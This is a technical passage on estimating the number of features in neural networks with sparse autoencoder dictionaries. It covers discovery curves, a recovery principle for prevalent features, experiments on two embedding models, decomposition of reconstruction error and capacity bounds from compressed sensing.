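Researchers can also extend a discovery curve by training larger dictionaries, which is how their lists of latents grew from thousands to millions. Of the three kinds of sampling effort, dictionary size fits the ecologists' methods worst. Those methods assume that further sampling repeats the same random process, as a second month of collecting in the same forest would, but training doesn't allocate a larger dictionary's latents at random.

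### Training allocates latents by how much they help

Ecologists' estimators assume that chance largely determines which species a collector misses. Chance matters less in SAE training, as Michaud and colleagues show with a simple model in which each feature is either present or absent and has a direction orthogonal to all the others. When a feature is present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent. If it has a latent, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly and the feature adds only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is less than 1. One latent for a feature of prevalence $p$ therefore lowers the average loss by $p(1-\lambda)$, and a second latent for the same feature doesn't lower it further. An SAE with $N$ latents minimizes its average loss by giving one to each of the $N$ most prevalent features.

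Suppose four features have prevalences of 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%. The best SAE with three latents represents the first three features and misses the fourth, no matter how many times the researcher repeats the training.

### The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. After finding latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, they studied what determined whether a concept had one. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model explained each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically identified the concept.

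"Scaling Monosemanticity" measured how a concept's frequency affects whether an SAE has a feature for it, using 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The paper chose concepts that a single word expresses with little ambiguity, and estimated how common each was by searching text similar to the SAEs' training data. The search overcounts some names, such as "lead", because they have other meanings.

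More frequent concepts were more likely to have their own latent, and the probability followed an S-shaped curve. In all three dictionaries, the probability reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The shares of dead latents that Templeton and colleagues report imply about 1.0 million alive latents in the smallest dictionary, 2.7 million in the middle one and 12 million in the largest. A concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens therefore had a slightly better than even chance of having its own latent in the largest dictionary. The three curves nearly coincided after the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents.

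They extend this rule to estimate that a once-in-a-billion concept needs about a billion alive latents. This assumes the rule holds for dictionaries about 80 times larger than the largest one they tested, although the three they tested differ in size by a factor of only 12. They add that if an SAE must see a feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of features. They also couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAE's training text or in Claude's mattered, because the two were very similar.

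A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The threshold therefore concerns whether a concept has a dedicated latent, which is what a discovery curve over dictionary sizes is meant to track.

The threshold also implies a shape for that curve. If concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, the $i$-th most common concept has frequency $c/i$ for some constant $c$. The concepts more frequent than $1/N$ are those with $i<cN$, so the number with a latent grows in proportion to $N$ and the curve is a straight line. If frequencies fall faster, as $c/i^2$, the number is $\sqrt{cN}$, so the curve rises more and more slowly but doesn't level off while concepts remain.

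### The recovery principle

Michaud and colleagues' simple model assumes that features don't overlap, although superposition makes them overlap. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, under certain conditions, dictionaries can recover the most prevalent features even when their directions overlap.

They start from a postulate about the network. It has $M$ features, which they call atomic, and every activation vector is exactly

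$$f(x)=A\,z(x)$$

The columns of $A$ are the feature directions, each of length 1, and $z(x)$ lists the features' strengths on input $x$. At most $K$ of the strengths are above zero. The directions must satisfy $\|Av\|\ge\gamma\|v\|$, for some fixed $\gamma>0$, whenever $v$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries. Two lists that each have at most $K$ strengths above zero differ in at most $2K$ entries, so this condition prevents two different lists from producing the same vector.

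If the inputs are also varied enough to include every combination of $K$ features at many strengths, the decomposition is unique in a strong sense. No exact dictionary can use fewer than $K$ entries per input, and any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries in total needs at least $2K$ on some inputs. In this setting the total number of features is definite, contrary to the coastline view. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the postulate.

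Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every feature, so the second theorem concerns dictionaries with $m<M$ entries. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of feature $i$, and number the features from most to least prevalent. The tail mass is the total prevalence of everything after the first $m$:

$$T(m)=\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

The theorem, which they call the recovery principle, states that a dictionary with $m$ entries recovers every feature for which

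$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. A feature is recovered when one dictionary entry points almost exactly along its direction and is active on almost the same inputs. The dictionary must use the correct $K$, and its loss must be within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. The two features in any pair must also sometimes occur apart.

The proof starts with a dictionary that contains only the $m$ most prevalent features. Its loss is at most $K$ times the tail mass, so a well-trained dictionary also has a small loss. If a feature is much more prevalent than the tail, the trained dictionary must reconstruct most of the combinations that include it. Suppose $K=2$ and the trained dictionary reconstructs "tennis" with "Paris" and "tennis" with "London". To reconstruct each plane of combinations, it needs a pair of entries that span nearly the same plane. The tennis–Paris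 and tennis–London planes meet only along the tennis direction, so the two pairs must share an entry that points in that direction.

For a power law $p_i\propto i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, the tail mass is about $m^{1-a}/(a-1)$ on the same scale. The condition then holds for

$$i\le\left(\frac{a-1}{C}\right)^{1/a}m^{\,1-1/a}$$

With $a=2$ and $m=131{,}072$, the theorem guarantees $362/\sqrt{C}$ features, and quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number. If $a$ is 1 or less, the tail mass is so large that the theorem guarantees nothing until the dictionary contains nearly all the features.

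The constant, which depends on $K$, weakens the guarantee further. For $K=32$, the smallest sparsity in the paper's experiments, the constant in the published proof exceeds $10^{77}$. With a constant that large, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a dictionary of any practical size will recover even one feature. Peng and colleagues say their bound is probably far from tight, because dictionaries trained on simulated data recovered a much larger fraction of the features. The theorem gives a reason to expect dictionaries to recover prevalent features first, but experiments are needed to show that they do so at practical sizes.

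### Why the curve doesn't reveal where it ends

Peng and colleagues don't discuss what their principle implies for estimating the total. One consequence follows from an idealised version, in which a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers exactly the $m$ most prevalent features. The number found is then

$$D(m)=\min(m,M)$$

The curve rises by one feature per latent until it reaches $M$, then stays flat. Suppose one network has 200,000 features and another has 200 million. Dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents would give the same curve for both, so no estimator could use the curve to distinguish the two networks.

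When a collector samples species at random, repeat catches indicate how many species are still uncaught. But in the idealised dictionary each latent has its own feature, so there are no repeats to count.

The ecologists' formulas would still return a number. Suppose a researcher trains nine dictionaries, doubling the size from 512 to 131,072, and treats them as nine sampling units in Chao2. The largest dictionary contains 65,536 features that are in no other, and another 32,768 features are in exactly two dictionaries. The estimate is

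$$131{,}072+\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{65{,}536^2}{2\times32{,}768}\approx189{,}000$$

The estimate would be 189,000 for both networks. If the researcher had stopped at 65,536 latents, it would have been about 94,000. The estimate grows with the size of the largest dictionary trained, much as the Chao1 estimate grows with sample size under a power law.

Only the corner at $M$ in such a curve shows how many features the network has. Beyond it, extra latents have no new feature to represent, so they would have to be dead, duplicate one another or split existing features. But training also produces latents like these when undiscovered features remain, so the corner might be hard to recognise. Until a researcher finds it, the curve supports only the claim that the network has at least as many features as the largest dictionary recovered.

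### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, usually for search. The models were Google's Gemini Embedding 2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with 4,096. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million vectors from each model, doubling the dictionary size at each step from 512 to 131,072 latents. The SAEs used 32 active latents per text at the four smallest sizes, 64 at the next three and 128 at the largest two.

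The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. A latent counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, in each of the larger dictionaries. About 70% of latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries were persistent across all five larger sizes.

Peng and colleagues also trained a second Gemini dictionary at three of the sizes, using a different random seed from the first. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the two-catch formula to those pairs, a calculation they didn't do.

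| Dictionary size | Gemini: persistent | Nemotron: persistent | Gemini: match in a second run of the same size | Two-catch estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% | 560 |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% | 4,700 |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% | 60,000 |

The estimated number of features in the same embedding model rises from 560 to 60,000 as the dictionary grows, and always stays between one and two times the dictionary size. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the dictionary size, which the researchers chose.

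The Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents kept 48.5% of them across larger sizes and 54.5% across two runs of the same size. Changing the size therefore disturbed its latents only a little more than changing the seed did. The comparison is less favourable for the smallest dictionary, but that dictionary had to match eight larger ones rather than two.

Comparing latents by their activations instead of their directions, with a correlation of at least 0.7 counted as a match, reduced the persistent share in the dictionaries of 4,096 to 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Setting the number of active latents to 128 in the smaller dictionaries also lowered persistence in most cases, including from 72.6% to 58.7% in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096.

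Prevalent latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. At dictionary sizes from 16,384 to 65,536, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 82% of the time for Gemini and 82% to 92% of the time for Nemotron. The researchers counted a latent as present only when its activation was above the median for its SAE. The relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. In the Pythia 70M seed study, by contrast, prevalence was a poor predictor of stability.

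The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different text share the features that are common in both. The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one that excluded them. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in the dictionary for another collection. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched between collections, and the median was 1%.

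This is good evidence that the matches don't come merely from similar text, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the text from that of the seed. Only 54.5% of latents in the 32,768-latent Gemini dictionary matched when the text was the same, so much of the disagreement between collections could have nothing to do with the text.

Real dictionaries therefore don't recover an exact prefix of the most prevalent features, and one might hope that the disagreements between runs would reveal how many features lie beyond it. They probably reveal only how blurred the boundary is. Suppose the $i$-th most prevalent feature gets a latent with probability

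$$\frac{1}{1+(i/r)^s}$$

The probability is one half at rank $r$ and falls more steeply for larger $s$. This assumed curve resembles the S-shaped curve for concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. When $M$ is much larger than $r$ and $s$ is above 1, summing over all ranks gives $1-1/s$ as the fraction of latents that two runs share. The 87.0% match at size 4,096 corresponds to $s\approx7.7$, and the 54.5% match at 32,768 to $s\approx2.2$. The two-catch estimate is then the dictionary size divided by $1-1/s$, which does not depend on $M$.

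More runs at the same size would find features further past the boundary, but slowly. A feature far down the list gets a latent with probability about $(r/i)^s$, so with $s=2.2$, finding features at ten times the rank takes about 160 times as many runs.

### Parent features lost and regained

The recovery principle needs an adjustment for hierarchies, because a specific feature such as "dog" never occurs without its parent, "pet". Peng and colleagues prove a version for families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is present whenever the parent is. If a family is common enough relative to the tail, a dictionary should have separate latents for the parent and both children. This seems to conflict with feature splitting, in which the general latent disappears as the dictionary grows.

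Their explanation is that splitting happens at intermediate dictionary sizes. Suppose training can use only one latent for the pet family. The best latent is mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and it is active on the whole family. With two latents, the best are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent is active for all pets. With three, each feature can have its own latent, so a latent for "pet" reappears. Peng and colleagues call the mixed directions molecules.

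They tested this with three hierarchies of known categories: the first letters and first two letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of about 69,000 cities, and the biological classification of about 123,000 species. For each category, they picked the latent and activation threshold that best identified its members in half of the data, then scored that choice on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

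In the Gemini dictionaries, the parent feature for words starting with "a" is lost and then regained. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" was active.

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 23.6% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

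In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent on most words beginning with "a". At 131,072 latents, the general latent again covered nearly all of those words, and separate two-letter latents remained.

The researchers conclude that feature splitting may come mostly from allowing too few active latents, rather than from dictionary size. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents per text, as in the largest, the parent feature was no longer temporarily lost. A discovery curve that changes size and sparsity together would mix the two effects.

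The example also shows that the count depends on whether latents are matched by decoder direction or by activation. The "a" latent in the dictionary of size 2,048 points in almost exactly the same direction as the one in the dictionary of size 131,072, with a weight of about 0.92 on that direction. Matching by decoder direction would count them as one feature, present all along. Matching by activation might not, because the smaller dictionary's latent misses most of the words. Decoder matching can therefore hide the loss of a parent feature at intermediate sizes.

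### Continuous features that absorb latents

A larger dictionary can also fill up without finding new features. The earlier simulation is an extreme case, in which an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. The general model of Michaud and colleagues shows when this happens.

They suppose that feature $i$ has prevalence proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that giving it $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that each extra latent helps only slightly, but that there is almost always some benefit in adding another. An SAE with $N$ latents in total chooses the $n_i$ that minimise

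$$\sum_i p_i\,n_i^{-\beta}$$

Adding a latent to feature $i$ reduces the loss by about $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. At the best allocation this reduction is the same for every feature, since otherwise moving a latent from one feature to another would lower the loss. So $n_i$ is proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, which falls with rank as $i^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)$.

If $\alpha<\beta$, then $\gamma<1$, and the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta<\alpha$, then $\gamma>1$, and the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features found then grows only as

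$$D(N)\propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the most common feature takes up about a third of all latents at every dictionary size, and a dictionary 100 times as large finds only about 25 times as many features. The curve of features found bends only because new latents go to features already found. A plot of distinct latents might not show this. A sphere in eight dimensions has room for at least 240 directions that are 60 degrees or more apart, so with a matching threshold of 0.7, one continuous feature could be counted as hundreds of kinds.

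Whether this happens in real dictionaries depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Michaud and colleagues could measure neither directly. To find plausible values of $\beta$, they trained SAEs on synthetic shapes. When the points lay on the surface of a sphere, the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, the SAE could use at least 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They think this second case is more realistic and is probably the strongest argument against large-scale absorption of latents.

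To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by activation frequency. Frequency fell with rank as a power law, with a slope of −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in the other. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, which would favour absorption if $\beta$ is small. However, the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so slopes this shallow would make $\alpha$ negative. Frequencies would then fall too slowly for common features to absorb most latents. The tail mass would also be too large for the recovery principle to give a useful guarantee. Both conclusions assume that latents activate about as often as the features they represent, which absorption and splitting make doubtful.

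The researchers also checked how many latents had a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction, as many would if thousands of them covered one low-dimensional feature. In Gemma Scope SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, few latents did. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE the researchers examined, the neighbours were dead. An SAE for Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, had many more near-duplicates, but these may be plain copies, which the sparsity penalty does little to discourage.

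### Does the list converge?

One interpretation of these experiments, the convergent one, is that a network has a definite set of features and larger dictionaries come closer to listing it. The persistent latents, the agreement across training text and the return of parent features all support this. So do the latents for one-letter and two-letter word beginnings. The median cosine of their directions with one another fell from 0.144 in the Gemini dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072, as one would expect if mixed latents were separating into their parts.

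Large dictionaries also had about as many highly prevalent latents as small ones, plus a longer tail of rare ones. Peng and colleagues compared this with k-means, which divides data into a chosen number of groups, and found that those groups became smaller as their number rose. On the coastline view, one might expect the latents to behave more like the k-means groups. The researchers note that the size and sparsity settings partly determine the shape of the latents' distribution, so this comparison is only suggestive.

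On a divergent reading, larger dictionaries mostly describe the same activations in more detail, and the list of features may never end. The falling agreement between runs supports this reading. Going from 512 to 4,096 latents added 3,584 latents, and the number with a match in a second run rose by about 3,100, or 86% of the increase. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 added 28,672 latents, but the number with a match rose by only about 14,300, or 50%. Another run would therefore not reproduce many of the latents found at the largest dictionary sizes.

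Less training per latent could explain some of the drop. Peng and colleagues used the same number of training steps at both sizes, so the average latent was active about 4 million times during training in the larger dictionary and 16 million times in the smaller one. Since longer training raised agreement between seeds in the Pythia 70M study, the share of matching latents might recover if the amount of training text increased with dictionary size.

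The analysis of mixed latents also gives limited support for convergence. Peng and colleagues express the directions in smaller dictionaries as sums of directions from the dictionary of 131,072 latents, so the largest dictionary's latents count as unmixed by definition. A dictionary of a million latents might show that some of them are mixtures too. The same limit applies to the hierarchies they found in the largest Gemini dictionary, such as food, then potatoes, then hash browns. The presence of all three levels is evidence that a larger dictionary can keep a general feature while adding specific ones, but it doesn't show whether "hash browns" would divide again.

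The two embedding models' dictionaries, with 131,072 latents each, shared about 11,000 latents (8%) at an activation correlation of 0.7 and about 27,000 at 0.5, which is less overlap than the convergent reading might suggest. The models may well represent different features, so the low overlap is weak evidence about whether either one has a definite set.

The convergent and divergent readings make different predictions for dictionaries of 262,144 and 524,288 latents trained on the same embeddings, with more active latents and proportionally more training. On the convergent reading, most latents that were stable at 131,072 should remain, with the same activations, and the new latents should be rarer features that also appear in a second run. On the divergent reading, many of the stable latents should turn out to be mixtures or split again, and the new ones should still differ between runs.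 Even a clear result for convergence would leave the total number of features unknown unless these dictionaries reached the corner of the curve. Running the same experiment on the internal layers of a language model, which Peng and colleagues suggest as the next step, would test whether their results hold for the activations that most SAE studies use.

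## Checking the count against reconstruction error and the capacity of the activation space

Species estimators give only a lower bound on the number of features, because very rare features have almost no effect on the counts. Two other checks don't require matching latents. Reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation vector a dictionary still gets wrong, may show that an estimate is too low. The size of the network limits how many features it could hold, so it may show that an estimate is too high.

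### How error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on activations from GPT-4, a large OpenAI language model. Their largest had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. They divided each SAE's squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation, so 1 means that the SAE explains nothing and 0 means perfect reconstruction. When they trained each SAE until it stopped improving, the error fitted this formula, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ the number active on each token:

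$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

With 64 active latents, the formula for reconstruction error simplifies to about $1.79\,n^{-0.19}+0.188$, where $n$ is the dictionary size. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the second stays constant.

| Latents | Shrinking part | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.187 | 0.374 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
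| 16,777,216 | 0.074 | 0.261 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.034 | 0.221 |

Halving the part of the error that shrinks as the dictionary grows takes a dictionary about 37 times as large. At 16 million latents, the constant part already makes up about 72% of the error. But the constant comes from fitting a curve, and no dictionary in the table has an error close to it. Gao and colleagues included it because it improved the fit substantially, although at first they saw no clear reason for it to exist.

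If activations were exact sums of a finite number of sparse features, as Peng and colleagues postulate, a large enough dictionary with enough active latents could reconstruct them perfectly. If the error never reached zero, one of these conditions would have to be false. The SAE might use too few latents per token, though this effect is small in the formula, where going from 32 to 128 active latents lowers the constant only from 0.199 to 0.177. Or the activations might contain something besides sparse features. Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise, which extra latents barely help to reconstruct. In that case, a dictionary could contain every feature and still leave an error of nearly 0.2.

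An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without having a complete or even sensible dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything by having a latent for every possible direction. We would learn nothing about the network's features from such a dictionary.

The curve also gives little evidence about the total number of features. Suppose each new latent captures one more feature and the error falls as in the table. The error then stops falling at about 0.22 if the network has a billion features, and at about 0.20 if it has a trillion. The two curves are identical up to a billion latents, and the largest trained dictionary in the table has only about a sixtieth as many.

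Reconstruction error can still be evidence that an estimate is far too low. If a Chao-type formula gave 300,000 features for this layer, we would need to explain why the error fell from 0.313 to 0.261 between 1 million and 16 million latents. Feature splitting could explain the drop, since finer versions of old latents also reduce error, so the conflict would justify investigating the estimate but would not refute it.

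How much the remaining error matters depends on the measure. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the largest SAE's reconstruction of them, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from deleting the activations entirely. The second figure looks much better because deleting a whole layer's activations does so much damage.

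### Splitting the remaining error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what the remaining error consists of. For an activation $\mathbf{h}$ with reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$, the error vector is $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. They looked for the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that best predicts the error from the activation itself, and split the error in two:

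$$\mathbf{e}=\underbrace{\mathbf{B}\mathbf{h}}_{\text{linear error}}+\underbrace{(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{B}\mathbf{h})}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Missing features should mostly end up in the linear part of the error. If their directions are at right angles to those the SAE has learned, projecting the activation onto the missing directions recovers exactly what the SAE left out, and projection is linear. The SAE's own mistakes, such as giving a latent the wrong strength, depend on its nonlinear encoder, so a linear map should predict them poorly.

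The team used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted $\mathbf{B}$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector, and less in larger dictionaries. For one SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the linear and nonlinear parts of the error were roughly equal.

At that layer, with about 60 active latents, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, while the total fell along a power law plus a constant. The fitted constant was higher than the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues therefore divided the error into three parts:

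- **Absent features** account for the part that shrinks as the dictionary grows.
- **Linear error** is the gap between the fitted constant and the nonlinear error, and remains at any size.
- **Nonlinear error** also remains at any size.

On this account, an arbitrarily large dictionary of the same kind would learn all the absent features but still leave two kinds of error. The extrapolation assumes that both trends continue far beyond the largest SAE and that sparsity stays the same. It may also apply only to middle layers, because the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew in the earlier and later layers tested. The estimated share of error from absent features has the same weakness as the constant in the GPT-4 formula. If the error from very rare features falls more slowly than the fitted power law, the fit will count some of it as permanent.

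To test the method on data where they knew the answer, the researchers treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were activations. They could then remove known latents, add noise to the activations, or add noise to the reconstruction. The estimated size of each kind of noise correlated with the amount they added, at 0.98 for noise in the activations and 0.90 for noise in the reconstruction.

The method failed a second test, which used 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, with about 100 active at a time. The team simulated an SAE by leaving out some directions and added no noise, so the estimated nonlinear error should have been zero however many were missing. Instead, it rose and then fell as they removed more directions. A likely reason is that tens of thousands of missing directions span the whole space, so no matrix can separate them from the ones that are present.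 Engels and colleagues note that random directions are a poor imitation of real activations. But a network with far more features than dimensions may have the same problem, in which case some of its "nonlinear" error comes from missing features.

In other tests, the nonlinear error looked slightly less like missing features. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Putting either part back into the model improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions.

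A better encoder should reduce the nonlinear error if that error comes from poor choices of active latents. The researchers tested this with a slower algorithm that searches for a good combination of latents on each token. It reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, which suggests that poor encoding isn't the main cause. The main cause could still be slightly wrong decoder directions.

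Later work has made other explanations for the remainder more plausible. Shi and colleagues review evidence that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions, although nobody knows how common either is. A sparse sum of fixed directions may never match such structures exactly. Shi and colleagues also report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several interpretability tests, so the five-point difference in interpretability is weaker evidence.

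### How many features a small error can hide

Error is a poor guide to the number of missing features because a feature contributes in proportion to how often it is active and to the square of its strength. Suppose 64 features of equal strength are active on every token, and their directions are nearly at right angles. Each then accounts for 1/64 of the squared length of the activation vector, or about 1.6%. A missing feature with prevalence $p$ adds $p/64$ to the average error, so an error of $E$ could hide

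$$\frac{64\,E}{p}$$

features of that prevalence.

In the formula for GPT-4, the shrinking part of the error is 0.074 at 16 million latents. If all of it came from missing features, the SAE would be missing about 4.7 active features per token. The error would be the same whether these were 47 features each present on a tenth of all tokens, 4.7 million each present on one token in a million, or 4.7 billion each present on one in a billion. If the one-in-a-billion features had a tenth of the usual strength, there could be 470 billion of them. Error therefore behaves much like sample coverage, which also gives little weight to a rare kind.

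Looking at the error on individual tokens instead of the average doesn't help much in detecting missing features. A missing feature adds only 1.6 percentage points to the error on a token where it is active, and the typical error is 26%. Engels and colleagues found that larger SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, so an unusually high error is more likely to indicate a passage that is generally hard to reconstruct than a particular missing feature.

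As with species, we can put an upper limit on the number of missing features by assuming a minimum prevalence, though here we must also assume a minimum strength. If every feature were active at full strength on at least one token in a million, the SAE could be missing at most 4.7 million features. But this assumption excludes the rarest and weakest features, which are the hardest to find.

### How many directions fit in the space

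Superposition depends on small overlaps between directions, and the number of directions that fit in $d$ dimensions grows enormously with the overlap allowed. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short version of the standard argument. Choose $M$ directions at random by setting each coordinate to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. The chance that two of them have a cosine larger than $\mu$ in size is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are about $M^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair overlaps too much is at most $M^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If this is below 1, a suitable set of directions must exist, which is the case whenever

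$$M< e^{d\mu^2/4}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, this bound guarantees about 28,000 directions at a maximum cosine of 0.1 and about $6\times10^{17}$ at 0.2. At the usual matching threshold of 0.7, it guarantees around $10^{217}$, so the space won't run out of room for latents that a researcher would count as distinct.

These numbers are lower bounds on how many nearly orthogonal directions fit. Features also don't need nearly orthogonal directions. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the features have almost the same direction, but the network can still read each one accurately using a separate set of reading directions. The direction used to read a feature only needs to have little overlap with the directions that represent the others. Counting nearly orthogonal directions therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the number of features.

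### How many active features the network can tell apart

A stricter requirement is that the activation vector should determine which features are active. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. If at most $K$ of $M$ features are active at once, its classic result is that recovery is possible when

$$d\ge C\,K\ln\frac{M}{K}$$

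for some constant $C$. Rearranging gives $M\le K\,e^{d/(CK)}$. For $d=4{,}096$, $K=64$ and an illustrative constant of 2, the exponent is 32, and $M$ can reach $64\times e^{32}$, or about $5\times10^{15}$. That is about 150 million times the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, so a limit this high excludes almost nothing.

As a theorem, the condition is sufficient and not necessary. In exact arithmetic, 128 numbers would be enough to identify any 64 active features, however many features there were. An upper limit arises only because real activations have limited precision. Shi and colleagues make this point, and a counting argument shows what follows from it. There are at least $(M/K)^K$ ways to choose which $K$ features are active. If noise limits each number in the vector to $b$ bits of usable information, the vector can distinguish at most $2^{bd}$ cases, so

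$$M\le K\,2^{\,bd/K}$$

This has the same form as the compressed-sensing formula, and a constant of 2 corresponds to about 0.72 bits per number. The limit is extremely sensitive to the noise and to $K$:

| Features active at once | Limit with $C=2$ | Limit with $C=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | $2\times10^{29}$ | $2.5\times10^{15}$ |
| 64 | $5\times10^{15}$ | 570 million |
| 128 | 1.1 billion | 380,000 |
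| 256 | 760,000 | 14,000 |

The bottom rows are informative only if they apply, and nobody knows whether they do because nobody has measured how many features a network has active at once. The number of active latents in an SAE is not a measurement of this, since the researcher chooses it.

The reconstruction results give a rough value for the noise. Suppose the whole constant of 0.188 in the GPT-4 formula were random noise, spread evenly over the dimensions. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, each dimension would carry about 1.2 bits, and a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 64 active features could represent up to around $10^{25}$ features. Noise would have to make up about 70% of the variance to lower that limit to 4 million features.

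Even this calculation assumes that the network must distinguish every possible combination of 64 features. A real network only has to handle the combinations that occur, and rare features take up little capacity on average. Encoding a billion independent features, each active on one token in a billion, would take only about 31 bits per token.

### Tighter limits from reading and computing

Garg and colleagues get a stricter condition by considering how a network uses its features. The next layer usually reads a feature with a weighted sum, which is a much simpler operation than the search that compressed sensing allows. They prove that reading every feature this way, to within a fixed error, requires at least on the order of

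$$\frac{K^2}{\ln K}\,\ln\frac{M}{K}$$

dimensions. They also prove that on the order of $K^2\ln M$ is enough. With 64 active features out of a billion, and the unknown constants set to 1, the compressed-sensing condition needs about 1,060 dimensions and weighted sums need about 16,300. A layer of 4,096 would satisfy the first and not the second.

Adding a bias and a nonlinear activation, as neurons and SAE encoders have, doesn't remove this limit. However, the theorem requires every combination of up to $K$ features to be readable, at any strength up to a fixed maximum. Shi and colleagues note that average accuracy can be quite different. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, reading fails only when features occur together. A network that tolerates occasional errors could therefore hold more features than the theorem suggests. The unknown constant could also change the result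 a great deal.

The network must also compute its features, and Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that this is far more demanding than storing them. They consider networks in which each output feature is true when two particular input features are both present. An architecture that can compute any ordered list of $m$ such outputs needs a different parameter setting for each list. There are at least $m!$ lists, so the parameters must hold at least $\log_2(m!)$ bits, or about $m(\log_2 m-1.44)$. The proof extends to networks that make some mistakes, and it doesn't depend on the type of network.

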